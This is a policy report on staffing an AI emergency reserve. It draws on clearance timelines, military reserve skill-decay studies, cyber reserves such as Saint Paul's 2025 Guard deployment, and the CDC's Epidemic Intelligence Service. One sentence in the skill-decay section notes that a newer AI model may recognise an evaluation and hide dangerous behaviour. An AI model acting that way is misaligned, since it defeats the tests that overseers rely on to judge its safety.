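|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret with SCI, six-month minimum | 180 | 0 | 0 | 164 |
| Top Secret, early 2026 average | 148 | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| Secret, early 2026 average | 85 | 0 | 0 | 259 |
| Preliminary decision, if it gives enough access | 24 | 15 | 45 | 320 |
| Expedited clearance | 7 | 32 | 62 | 337 |
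| Clearance before the crisis | 0 | 39 | 69 | 344 |

Clearing someone in advance removes the entire 148-day wait, but it saves only a week compared with an expedited clearance. Its main advantages over expediting are a full investigation and less dependence on a leader's attention at a chaotic moment. A fast track would still be worth having for experts nobody thought to recruit beforehand.

Even people with clearances face some delay. Building passes, computers and accounts normally take a few weeks, according to O'Brien and colleagues. If this delayed arrival from 7 days to 21, the 69 useful days would fall to 55.

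A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 500 people would cost at least $2.5 million. Spread over five years of membership, that is about $1,000 per person a year, not counting continuous vetting and the staff to follow up on alerts. Clearing people in advance also means storing intimate details about people whom foreign intelligence services would like to identify. In 2015 hackers compromised federal vetting files on more than 22 million people.

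Clearances can also lapse. A contractor who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance, although a recent favourable decision may speed up the process. Reservists on contract could therefore lose their clearances during a long quiet period. The joint exercises proposed for the reserve could prevent this if they included some classified work at least once every two years.

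## Military reserves and the fading of unused skills

Classified exercises every two years might preserve a reservist's clearance, but they would do much less to maintain the skills the reservist was recruited for. For generations, armed forces have had to keep civilians ready to serve and, in wartime, recall people who have not practised for years. The US Army has measured how much such people forget.

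### The parts of a working reserve

Almost every American military enlistment contract carries a commitment of up to eight years, according to HonestMOS's *The IRR*, a guide for veterans. Some soldiers who leave full-time service before the commitment ends join a reserve unit that trains regularly. Others spend the remaining years in the Individual Ready Reserve (IRR), a pool of people who have returned to civilian life but whom the government can recall in a war or national emergency.

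Army Reserve soldiers traditionally train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, which comes to 39 days (24 weekend days and 15 days of annual training), according to the RAND report *Soldier preferences and retention effects of changes in Army Reserve training requirements*. Full-time soldiers have about 240 training days (Hagman and Phelps, 1999, *Research Pays Off for the Reserve Component*), so reserve units have less than a sixth of the time to reach comparable standards.

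Pay follows a similar ratio. Each weekend day counts as two drill periods, and each period earns one day's basic pay, so a reservist receives 63 days' pay a year (48 + 15). The military calculates pay on a 360-day year, so a reservist's basic pay is 17.5% of that of a full-time soldier of the same rank and experience. For one full-time soldier's basic pay, the Army can pay almost six reservists. The real saving is smaller, because this comparison leaves out equipment, allowances, initial training and the full-time staff who run reserve units. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites an estimate of $36,000 per recruit for basic training alone.

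Since 1994 the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act has protected reservists' civilian jobs. A reservist who gives notice and returns on time can reclaim the job, with the seniority and pay rises that uninterrupted work would have brought. The protection generally covers up to five years away from one employer, and emergency call-ups usually do not count towards that limit. For a year after an activation of more than 180 days, the employer needs good cause to dismiss the reservist. The employer does not have to pay wages during the absence. In 2022 Congress gave the same rights to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's civilian reservists, and it could do the same for AI specialists without enlisting them in the military.

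The law also specifies who may activate the reserve. According to HonestMOS, the president can order up to 200,000 reservists to duty without a national emergency and up to a million during one. Reservists then join an existing chain of command. National Guard units usually answer to their state's governor, but the president can bring them under federal command. President Trump's order for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve has no comparable provision for activating its members.

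### From call-up to arrival

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 led to the largest American mobilisation since the Second World War. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm After Action Report* (1992) gives the dates:

| Event | Date | Days since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait | 2 August 1990 | 0 |
| President Bush authorises a reserve call-up | 22 August | 20 |
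| The Army activates its first reserve units | 25 August | 23 |
| The first reserve units deploy to Saudi Arabia | 7 September | 36 |
| The Army recalls 20,000 members of the IRR | 20 January 1991 | 171 |
| The ground war begins | 24 February | 206 |

Legal authority to call up reserves saves little time if the person who holds it hesitates. The president took 20 days to decide, and the first units left 16 days after that. In a 60-day AI crisis, the same timetable would leave 24 days for work, even if nobody needed further training.

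The reserve units called up early in the Gulf War were ready fastest because they did support work such as transport, which is much the same in peace and war. A combat brigade has to rehearse manoeuvres with thousands of people. The National Guard's 48th Infantry Brigade entered federal service on 30 November 1990, and the Army certified it as ready 90 days later, on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped. An AI reserve would probably be ready sooner if its members worked alone or in pairs than if they had to learn to work as one large team during the crisis.

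The Army Research Institute, which employs psychologists and other behavioural scientists, attempted its own small surge by offering to speed up three projects, including a rapid course in tank gunnery and a computer tutor for Arabic linguists. The war ended before these projects produced results, but the institute's technical advice, on subjects such as night vision, was useful immediately. In a crisis of a few months, experts may likewise contribute more by applying what they already know than by starting new research.

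### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army tried to bring civilian technologists into this system through Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes its members as senior technology executives who serve part-time in the Army Reserve and advise on particular projects. The first four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab (Defence Connect, *American tech leaders inducted into US Army's Executive Innovation Corps*). They became lieutenant colonels through direct commissions, which let the armed forces appoint civilian professionals as officers without years in the lower ranks.

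The officers committed to about 120 hours a year, some of which they could work remotely. That is 15 eight-hour days, compared with the usual 39 days. They also did not have to complete ordinary basic training. Terms this light may be the only way to recruit such people.

The obvious objection is that the officers advise an organisation that buys technology from their industry. Palantir, for example, sells software to the Army. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that ethics watchdogs were asking for answers about conflicts of interest when the second group joined in June 2026. The Army had said at the launch that the officers would not work on projects involving their employers or share information with them. That rule is harder to apply to general advice than to individual contracts, because an executive who persuades the Army to buy more commercial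 AI helps the whole industry, including his own company.

The second group's three members were an executive from Cloudflare, one from the venture capital firm Sutter Hill and one who used to work at Reddit. That made seven officers in the first year. The Navy wants to recruit technology experts into its Reserve in a similar way, through a new innovation unit, as Harper (2026) reported in *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline for bringing private sector*.

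The detachment shows that well-known technologists will accept a commission. It offers little evidence about emergencies, because its officers advise on modernisation. The U.S. Army says the unit recruits at the executive or "C-suite" level, but in an AI crisis a government would mostly need people who test models themselves, which a chief technology officer may not have done for years. An AI reserve could use the same direct commission and light schedule but would do better to offer them to working engineers.

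### What recalled soldiers had forgotten

Detachment 201's members work with technology every day, but many members of the IRR have civilian jobs unlike their military ones, and before the Gulf War the Army did little to keep their skills fresh. In February 1990, GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* found that most members had received no mobilisation training in fiscal 1987 and 1988. GAO also found that the Army had moved almost $18 million of its $72 million mobilisation training budget for fiscal 1988 to other uses. In *The Individual Ready Reserve*, an Army War College paper, Lieutenant Colonel Haywood West likewise found no standard, effective refresher programme.

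Eleven months after the GAO report, the Army recalled 20,000 of these people. Robert Wisher and three colleagues at the Army Research Institute studied a sample of them and found that skills and knowledge had faded most in the first months out of the service and more slowly after that (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994, *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*). Soldiers' earlier scores on a general aptitude test and on tests of their military job helped predict how much they would forget.

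But Kenneth Evans, also at the institute, followed a company of 241 light infantrymen in the same recall and saw little apparent decay in their basic skills. The two findings may be compatible, since infantrymen practise the basics far more than most soldiers practise specialised tasks.

The Army had recalled people who had been out for no more than 12 months, assuming they would need the least retraining. Wisher and colleagues tested that assumption in a 1993 mobilisation exercise. They analysed results from 76 combat engineers, whose work includes laying mines and building bridges. All were volunteers, and some had left active duty more than ten years before. Half had served at least one full tour, and the rest had done only their initial training.

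The engineers had five days of retraining. They spent two on fitness, weapons and general soldiering, and three on 18 engineering tasks. Researchers gave them a written test before the course and an equivalent one afterwards.

| Test questions | Average correct before | Average correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering tasks in the course | 62% | 74% |
| General soldiering tasks in the course | 56% | 58% |
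| Tasks not in the course | 48% | 48% |

The average engineer reached 70%, the researchers' threshold for proficiency, in less than a week. But the gain was limited to what the engineering lessons covered. A refresher for AI reservists would therefore have to cover the tasks that the crisis later required, and nobody can be sure what those will be.

Experience and aptitude made a consistent difference to the engineers' scores and to how much they gained, but time away did not. After the course, 75% of those with a full tour were proficient, compared with 53% of those with only initial training. The share was 93% among people in the upper half on the aptitude test and 47% among those in the lower half. Wisher and colleagues concluded that the Army should also choose people by experience and aptitude, and consider those who had been out for up to 36 months.

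These results apply to volunteers doing step-by-step tasks, and the hands-on tests came immediately after each lesson. Wisher and colleagues warned that a soldier may copy an instructor correctly and lose the "skill" minutes later. Results were mixed in other specialties. Hagman and Phelps reported that helicopter pilots needed more flying practice the longer they had been away, but less if they had more military flying hours. For medics, time away mattered less than aptitude, experience and whether their civilian job matched their military one.

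The last finding is the most useful for an AI reserve. Reservists who test models for a living practise the relevant skills at their employer's expense, but those who have left such work to teach or manage no longer get that practice, so an organiser should record who has changed jobs.

### How fast skills fade

Researchers usually express skill decay as an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average score after disuse − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

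A value of −1 means that a person who was exactly average after training now performs like someone near the 16th percentile of the original group. Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles in this way in 1998. Tatel's dissertation reproduces their figures:

| Time without use | Number of results | Average effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
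| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Elsewhere Tatel gives the last figure as −1.40. Across all the results, decay grows with time, as summaries of the study often say, but the figures in the table are far from a smooth curve. The loss after 8–14 days is larger than the loss after a year, probably because the rows contain different tasks. Half of the results cover a week or less, and only three cover more than a year, the period that matters most to a reserve.

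Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33). Both results are discouraging for AI work, which is mental and depends on getting the answer right. However, the mental tasks in the sample included memorising nonsense syllables, which is not much like investigating a model.

Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covers material closer to real jobs. It found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long skills went unused. Skills for tasks with many steps or changing conditions lasted better than those for simpler tasks, but skills that needed more careful sequencing and timing faded faster. If that pattern holds for AI emergencies, reservists would keep much of their technical understanding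 but lose the routines for working together. That would be a reason to spend refresher time on joint exercises rather than lectures.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's study, combines 1,344 results on skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

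People usually regain a forgotten skill faster than they learn a new one. Tatel describes an experiment in which a psychologist practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained in 11 days. One self-taught typist is weak evidence, but later studies of the same kind also found that relearning was faster. This is a major reason for having a reserve, because former specialists can start from partial knowledge.

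### When the skill itself goes out of date

Refresher training can restore a forgotten skill, but it doesn't help when the method itself no longer works. In the 1980s the Army Research Institute built a computer course that improved the skills of reserve tank mechanics. By 1999, according to Hagman and Phelps, the course was out of date because the reserves had received newer tanks. Even mechanics who remembered everything from the course would have needed new training.

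Time away may have mattered so little to the combat engineers partly because a knot or an old mine works the same way after ten years. AI specialists cannot count on the same stability, because a test that revealed dangerous behaviour in one model may miss it in the next, especially if the newer model can recognise the test. Reservists who trust the old method could then give false reassurance, which may be worse than admitting they don't know.

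Some knowledge should last longer. Statistics, experimental design and the habit of looking for other explanations stay useful when models change, as do good relations with the people who run the agency. Knowledge of software tools, access procedures and a particular model's weaknesses goes out of date much sooner, so a refresher should focus on those.

### How often to refresh an AI reservist

A rough calculation can combine the two problems. Suppose that a significantly different model replaces the leading one every four months, each refresher lasts two days, and a crisis is equally likely at any time. The table uses Tatel's predicted loss of accuracy at the end of each interval.

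| Time between refreshers | Training days a year | Predicted loss just before the next refresher (*d*) | New models missed, on average, when a crisis begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | −0.48 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 4 | −0.72 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 2 | −1.18 | 1.5 |

Annual training looks too rare for anyone who has stopped working with current models. By the end of the year, such a person would have lost more than a standard deviation of accuracy and would often be one or two models behind. A refresher every three months is a reasonable minimum for this group. Reservists who test leading models in their ordinary jobs need less. The two exercises a year that O'Brien and colleagues suggest would probably keep them familiar with government systems and with each other.

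Organisers could shorten the sessions by sending material in advance. Hagman and Phelps report that home study significantly cut the time recalled pilots spent at the training site. An unscheduled briefing would also make sense whenever the usual tests don't work on a new model.

Eight days a year is about half of Detachment 201's 120 hours and a fifth of an ordinary reservist's commitment. It would cost about $5,000 per member in pay, based on the federal rate that gave $24,000 for 38 days in the National Reserve Digital Corps. Travel, instructors and computers would be extra.

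The decay rate is the only measured figure in this estimate, and it comes from physical skills such as surgery and typing. Applying it to AI work is a judgment, as are the four-month interval, the two-day session and the decision that half a standard deviation is an acceptable loss. Drawing on the Army's 1993 exercise, organisers could replace some of this guesswork by testing reservists before each refresher, on a model they have not seen, and comparing them with people who do the work full-time. If the gap is small, organisers can wait longer before the next session.

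## Cyber reserve forces

Several governments have built or tried to build cyber reserves from people who defend computer networks for a living. These specialists keep their skills current through their regular jobs, but in a large attack their own employers will want them too.

### Estonia's volunteers

In early 2007, amid political unrest over Estonia's history with Russia, attackers flooded government and infrastructure websites with traffic for several weeks. Volunteers later formed a Cyber Defence Unit inside the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary organisation that traces its origins to 1918. Virus Bulletin (2011) reported that the unit was holding regular weekend exercises by 2011. The League's *Defence League General info* puts its total membership at about 18,000, and the cyber unit is a small part of that.

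Most League units cover a district, but the cyber unit works nationwide and answers directly to the League's commander. Many members live and work abroad and take part online, according to the Estonian Defence League. Some of the unit's specialists may therefore work for employers that an attack on Estonia would not affect.

*The Estonian Defence League Act* (Riigi Teataja) provides for the League to help with cyber security "under the direction of a competent authority", so its volunteers do not need their own legal power to enter other people's systems. An AI reserve could do the same by placing its members under an agency that already has the necessary powers. More is known about the Estonian unit's exercises than about its work in real attacks, so it is stronger evidence that specialists will volunteer for weekend training than that they will turn up in a crisis.

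### American states and the National Guard

Michigan set up a volunteer Cyber Civilian Corps in the early 2010s, but at first it could act only after the governor declared an emergency. A 2017 law let local governments, schools, nonprofits and businesses ask for help directly. It also required background checks and protected volunteers from most lawsuits over their work. Ohio created a Cyber Reserve in 2019 and made it part of the state's militia, so the governor can call it up. No national version exists, but Route Fifty's *Could civilians help fill the cyber talent gap?* (2018) describes a proposal for one, which the Department of Homeland Security would fund and which would include students as well as professionals.

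Most states rely more on the National Guard, whose part-time soldiers already have military vetting and a chain of command. More than 1,000 troops and civilian experts took part in the Guard's 2026 Cyber Shield exercise, which focused on the power sector, according to DefenseScoop. The Guard has also tested a reporting tool, the Cyber 9-Line, that lets a state unit send incident details to specialists at US Cyber Command and receive an analysis of the malware. A small local team can then get help from scarce specialists without waiting for them to travel.

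DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pushing for more integration of National Guard, Reserve personnel* reports that confusion over what Guard and Reserve forces are legally allowed to do has sometimes held back their use by both states and the federal government. The Pentagon did not complete changes that three earlier defence laws had asked for. The fiscal 2026 defence act orders another study of how to bring reservists into Cyber Command's main force, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

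### Saint Paul, July 2025

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025) reported that the Minnesota Guard's cyber unit had existed for eight years before it first deployed to an attack on computer systems in its own state. The attack was on Saint Paul, the state capital, and the mayor's office gave legislators a day-by-day account in the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025). The final date below comes from Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025).

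| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 July | Security software flags odd activity on a backup server, and staff disable the compromised accounts |
| 2 | 26 July | The city hires Moxfive, a private incident-response firm |
| 4 | 28 July | Attackers try to encrypt servers, and the city shuts down its whole network |
| 5 | 29 July | The mayor declares an emergency and the governor activates the Guard |
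| 8 | 1 August | Guard members begin installing detection software in city buildings |
| 11 | 4 August | Nine more Guard members arrive |
| 17–19 | 10–12 August | About 3,000 employees reset their passwords in person and have their devices scanned |
| 21 | 14 August | The Guard leaves after 17 days |
| 90 | 22 October | The city has restored 75% of its systems |

Most of the delay came before the Guard was called in. City staff first mistook the intrusion for one of the attacks they routinely repel, and the governor acted the day after the shutdown. The Guard then moved quickly because it had prepared. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Morgan, who directs its cyber coordination cell, had already decided who would go and had the phone numbers of everyone who came from the FBI, the Secret Service and the state agencies.

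Moxfive did the forensic work and guided the recovery plan, while Guard members installed software on thousands of devices, strengthened the security of Microsoft systems, and helped reconnect police cars to the dispatch system. By 6 August the installation was 81% complete. A competent technician can start these tasks within days in an unfamiliar organisation, so ramp-up time was short. In an AI emergency, surge staff might likewise be most useful running standard tests or checking access logs, under a few people who know the failing system well.

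The 34 Guard members who served supplied at most about 520 person-days of work, assuming nine arrived on 4 August and the rest were there from the start. Two full-time employees do roughly that much in a year. Hiring two more people would have been less trouble for the city, but they could not have done that much work in 17 days.

The mayor's office credits the Guard with speeding up the recovery, but it had received the Guard's help and was writing partly to thank its commander. Nobody can say how long the city would have taken alone. A quarter of the city's systems were still down more than two months after the Guard left, so even after a successful surge, the permanent staff had a lot of work left to do. The immediate response cost $2.5 million, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). The state later contributed $1.2 million in disaster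 aid.

### The federal reserve that Congress never created

In March 2020, the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service recommended that federal agencies be able to call up cybersecurity experts who had left government, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended that Congress assess a military cyber reserve. A Senate bill took up the first proposal in 2021. As printed in the Congressional Record (*Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Act*, 2022), the bill would have let the cybersecurity agency CISA activate up to 30 reservists at a time after a significant incident, each for up to six months.

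Members would have needed cybersecurity expertise and earlier work in or for government, so they would have been more likely to have held a security clearance. CISA would have screened them for conflicts of interest and paid for new clearances. While activated, they would have been federal employees with job protection at least as strong as a military reservist's. Under the bill, a study would have examined whether to penalise people who ignored a call.

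The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1324, Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2021) estimated that the reserve would cost $63 million through 2026. Each activated reservist would cost about $440,000 a year, half for pay and benefits and half for equipment and software. An AI reserve would have a similar cost for computing power on top of pay. The office also expected CISA to hire ten people to run the programme, at about $2 million a year. Keeping 30 posts filled with people who serve six months a year takes at least 60 members, so administration alone would cost up to $33,000 per member a year, over three times the $10,000 assumed for readiness in the invented example at the start.

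That estimate assumed CISA would keep all 30 posts filled all year. A reserve used this way supplies temporary staff and would have nobody extra to send in an emergency.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 December 2022, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended two weeks later. Senators Jacky Rosen and Marsha Blackburn introduced a new version in March 2023, with a companion bill for the Army. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023) records a 10 to 1 vote in favour that May. In July Rosen offered the plan as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as the Congressional Record (2023) shows. Neither the bill nor the amendment became law. LegiScan's *Department of Homeland Security Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023) lists the bill as dead, and the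 Army version never left committee. No successor bill or pilot seems to have followed.

Low priority probably explains this, rather than open opposition, since almost nobody voted against the idea. The bill offered no new money, so CISA would have had to find perhaps $17 million a year in its existing budget. The Pentagon showed little more enthusiasm. Congress told it in the 2021 defence act to study a civilian cyber reserve, but it failed to produce the study. Congress then ordered one from an outside organisation and restricted funds for the department's principal cyber adviser until that study arrived, according to Federal News Network.

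The bill's prospects have worsened since. Rand Paul, who cast the only vote against it in 2023, became the committee's chairman in 2025, and CISA has lost many of the permanent staff whom reservists would join. Even if the bill had become law, preparing the 30-person pilot could have taken as long as 14 months. CISA would have had up to 60 days to begin its study and another year to deliver a plan, and could not have started the pilot before then.

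### Europe's reserve of companies

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve enrols companies instead of individuals. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contracts in advance with private security firms, which help when a government or EU institution asks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides the legal basis. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) announced €36 million for the reserve.

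ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that each firm must pass a check on who ultimately controls it. This guards against foreign ownership but does not vet the analyst who logs into a ministry's network. The firm works with the affected body's permission, because that body asks for the help. The Act requires the agreement between them to settle liability.

If no one needs the firms for an emergency, ENISA can convert the services it has already bought into preventive work. This answers the most common complaint about reserves, that the public pays for people to wait. The AI retainer contracts proposed in the United States could include the same option, with experts testing government systems in years without an emergency.

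Spread over 27 member states, the reserve's €36 million is about €1.3 million each, less than Saint Paul spent on its immediate response. The money also has to cover Moldova, which was already eligible, and Ukraine, which joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). The reserve can usefully supplement national teams, but it could not support several countries through a serious attack at once.

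| Design | Size | Lawful access to others' systems | Public money | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit | Small part of an 18,000-member League | Under a competent authority | Volunteers serve in their spare time | Better known for exercises |
| Minnesota Guard cyber unit | 34 people sent to Saint Paul | City's request and governor's order | Guard's share of costs unclear | First in-state attack after eight years |
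| Proposed federal reserve | Up to 30 active at once | As CISA employees | $63 million estimated through 2026 | None |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Contracted companies | At the affected body's request | €36 million | ENISA's overview gives no count |

### When employers need the same people

The Army Times' *In a cyberattack disaster, DoD needs backup squad to fix networks* (2021) pointed out that many of the Guard and Reserve's cyber troops work for leading security firms in civilian life. A governor who activates one of them takes a defender away from somebody else. The country has no more specialists than before, so it gains only if the person's work is worth more in the new place than in the old one.

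The gain was easy to see in Saint Paul because the attack hit one city and left most nearby employers unaffected. If the same attackers had hit hospitals, banks and utilities across Minnesota, some of those 34 people might have been more useful in their regular jobs.

The Guard resolves the conflict by compelling its members to serve, and their employers have to manage without them. Estonia might get help from members abroad. The federal bill excluded current federal employees and members of the military's drilling reserve, which would have kept two parts of government from both counting the same person. It had no similar protection for private employers, but with only 30 people active at once, the burden on them would have been slight.

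Europe's design comes closest to a solution, because the employer itself promises the help and can hire enough staff to provide it. But security firms also have private customers, who will all call at once in a wide attack, so the promise's reliability depends on the contract's terms for who gets help first. In *Incoming*, Matthews, a retired US Air Force major general, suggests an American cyber corps modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft to the military for emergencies. This model also secures the employer's consent beforehand.

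The number of people an AI reserve could call on would depend on how many companies were in trouble. If one company's model failed, its competitors could probably spare some evaluators, and OPM's draft rule against advising on one's own employer would leave the failing company's staff at work there, where they were most needed. If researchers found a dangerous flaw common to all the leading models, every company would want to keep its own people. An organiser should therefore count the members available in each case and plan around the second count, which would consist mostly of academics, nonprofit staff and people who had recently left the industry.

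### The flood of software flaws in 2026

AI systems found many software flaws in 2026, but there is little sign that any of these reserves has grown as a result. In October, Nebraska's governor authorised Guard help after an incident disrupted phones and closed county offices (Topping, 2026, *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones*). Nothing reported at the time linked the incident to a flaw found by AI. As of September, state technology officials still said they needed more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*).

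Congress has mostly considered other remedies. In June 2026 the Senate narrowly rejected a proposal for a separate military cyber service (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). A House amendment from the same month would give such a service its own reserve and auxiliary. After the technology outages in November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*), though a review board does not supply people to repair failures.

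Reserves are also a poor fit for this problem, because flaws appear every day and fixing one usually takes somebody who knows the software. Utah's director of AI, Christian Napier, argues in Knell's *Cyber in the AI Era* (2026) that security teams now have to use AI themselves. Human reserves would make more sense when one urgent repair had to be installed on thousands of machines within days, as the detection software was in Saint Paul.

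## Disease detectives, the Civilian Response Corps and humanitarian rosters

Epidemics, like cyberattacks, can begin almost anywhere and need specialists within days. Since 1951 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has prepared for them by employing some of its emergency staff full time. Officers of its Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), often called disease detectives, serve for two years and learn by investigating real outbreaks.

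CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports a total of 95 officers in the classes of 2024 and 2025. The 47 who started in July 2025 came from 340 applicants. Fifteen were physicians and five were veterinarians, but almost half were scientists with doctorates in fields including anthropology and zoology. Many therefore joined knowing how to do research but had probably never run an outbreak investigation.

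### Training on small emergencies

An investigation usually begins when a state health department asks CDC for help. CDC sends officers, with experienced staff to guide them, on a mission called an Epi-Aid, which typically lasts one to three weeks. The state stays in charge, so the officers can work under its legal powers. CDC can send the officers quickly because it has already hired, vetted and trained them.

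Most of these emergencies are small. In fiscal 2025, officers helped Texas investigate measles in a community with low vaccination rates, and helped Maryland with an outbreak involving new drugs. In Wyoming, they investigated guests' exposure to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms start, and guests soon go home, so such cases give officers practice in tracing people fast.

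An investigation in Alabama is a closer parallel to an AI failure. Patients at three healthcare facilities in Colbert County had severe reactions after injections of ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic, and some died. When the Alabama health department asked for help, nobody knew the cause or how many people it had affected. In such an investigation, the first steps are to decide which symptoms count as a case and search medical records for cases that doctors missed. Investigators then compare the patients who fell ill with those who had the same injection and stayed well, to find out whether the fault lies in the drug, how staff prepared it, or something else the patients had in common. If one AI model gave dangerous advice at three hospitals, evaluators would similarly have to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the hospitals' software or how staff used it.

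Officers who do this work repeatedly have little time to lose their skills, and they get to know the people they will work with in a larger emergency. Of the 95 officers, 42 worked at least partly in state, local, tribal or similar organisations, and the other 53 worked at CDC's own sites. The first group grew from 16 of the 48 officers in the class of 2024 to 26 of the 47 in the class of 2025. An officer who already works in a health department when an outbreak reaches it doesn't have to be called up and needs very little time to get started.

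### What two years of readiness cost

CDC advertises pay of at least $81,000 a year for the class that starts in 2027, with up to $20,000 more for some physicians. At the minimum rate, pay for 95 officers would cost about $7.7 million a year. The minimum salary is about eight times the $10,000 per person in the invented reserve at the start, but CDC gets a full year's work for it.

If an officer spent 40 days a year on emergencies and CDC charged the entire $81,000 to those days, each day would cost about $2,000, compared with $5,100 plus crisis pay in the hypothetical reserve. The 40 days are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out benefits, travel and supervisors. Even so, full-time staff can be cheaper than reservists where emergencies are frequent, though not if years pass without one and the staff have no other useful work.

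EIS gets about seven applicants for each place, despite paying doctors and scientists much less than many could earn elsewhere. The training and the career it leads to are probably part of the attraction. A similar AI service might recruit recent PhD graduates, but it would struggle to attract experienced engineers from AI companies.

CDC cannot enlarge the service during an epidemic. According to CDC's *Applying to be a Fellow*, candidates for the class of 2027 had to apply by 19 June 2026 and cannot start until July 2027. A fast Epi-Aid therefore depends on routine recruitment that began more than a year earlier.

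Former EIS officers form an informal reserve. The programme has 4,175 alumni, and CDC reports that 90% of graduates continue in public health work. More than a third of current state epidemiologists served in EIS, as did 44% of state public health veterinarians. Alumni have no duty to return to CDC, and many must be retired or dead. Their value lies more in where they work. A state epidemiologist who has run Epi-Aids can recognise an unusual outbreak and knows whom to ask for help, which shortens the delay before anyone raises the alarm.

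### The dismissals of February 2025

EIS had about 140 officers in two classes in February 2025, and it came close to losing many of them when the Trump administration was dismissing recently hired federal workers. On 14 February, officials told the class of 2024 to expect termination emails that afternoon and the class of 2023 that its status was still under review, according to The Standard's *Trump admin fires CDC*. About 30 officers were safe for the moment because they had joined through the US Public Health Service, which has its own hiring system.

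The emails to the class of 2024 were part of a plan to dismiss nearly 1,300 CDC employees. Officials told the Associated Press that the final number was closer to 700 (Newsday, 2025). The officers kept their jobs. Meador reports in *Q&A*, an American Public Health Association article, that the administration reversed the decision after an uproar.

A federal hiring freeze then threatened the next class, and each class makes up about half the service. The health department granted an exemption, CBS News reported, and the new officers started in July.

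EIS is still running, but it had 95 officers in February 2026, about a third fewer than a year earlier. Applications fell from 340 for the class of 2025 to 274 for the class of 2026, which has only 40 places. If nobody from the 2025 class has left, EIS now has 87 officers. The dismissals may have discouraged applicants, although the figures alone cannot show that. An AI reserve would face the same risk, because specialists with other offers have little reason to join a programme that officials might close without warning.

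### A civilian corps for countries after war

The State Department tried to build a much larger force. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an internal State report concluded that the US government had no standing group of civilians who could plan or run a country's rebuilding, according to GAO's *Stabilization and Reconstruction* (2007). The department set up a coordinating office in 2004 and sent out the first members of a small pilot corps in 2006. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice formally launched the Civilian Response Corps in July 2008. Its members were to include police trainers, judges, engineers and public administrators.

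The corps had three tiers. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping and Stabilization Missions Abroad*, a history of the programme. The last column gives the number of members the history lists as abroad on 6 January 2012.

| Tier | Members | Notice to deploy | Planned size | Size, January 2012 | Abroad, 6 January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Full-time government responders | 48 hours | 250 | 131 | 36 |
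| Standby | Government employees with other jobs | 30 days | 2,000 | 590 | 6 |
| Reserve | State and local officials, private experts | 45–60 days | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Another nine people from the coordinating office were abroad that day, which brought the total to 51 in ten countries. Thirty of them were in Afghanistan and 11 in Sudan.

Among active members, 27% were abroad, compared with 1% of standby members. The count does not show how many standby members State had asked to go, so many of the other 584 might have gone if asked. But the department was getting little use from its standby list, which shrank from 1,062 people in January 2011 to 590 a year later.

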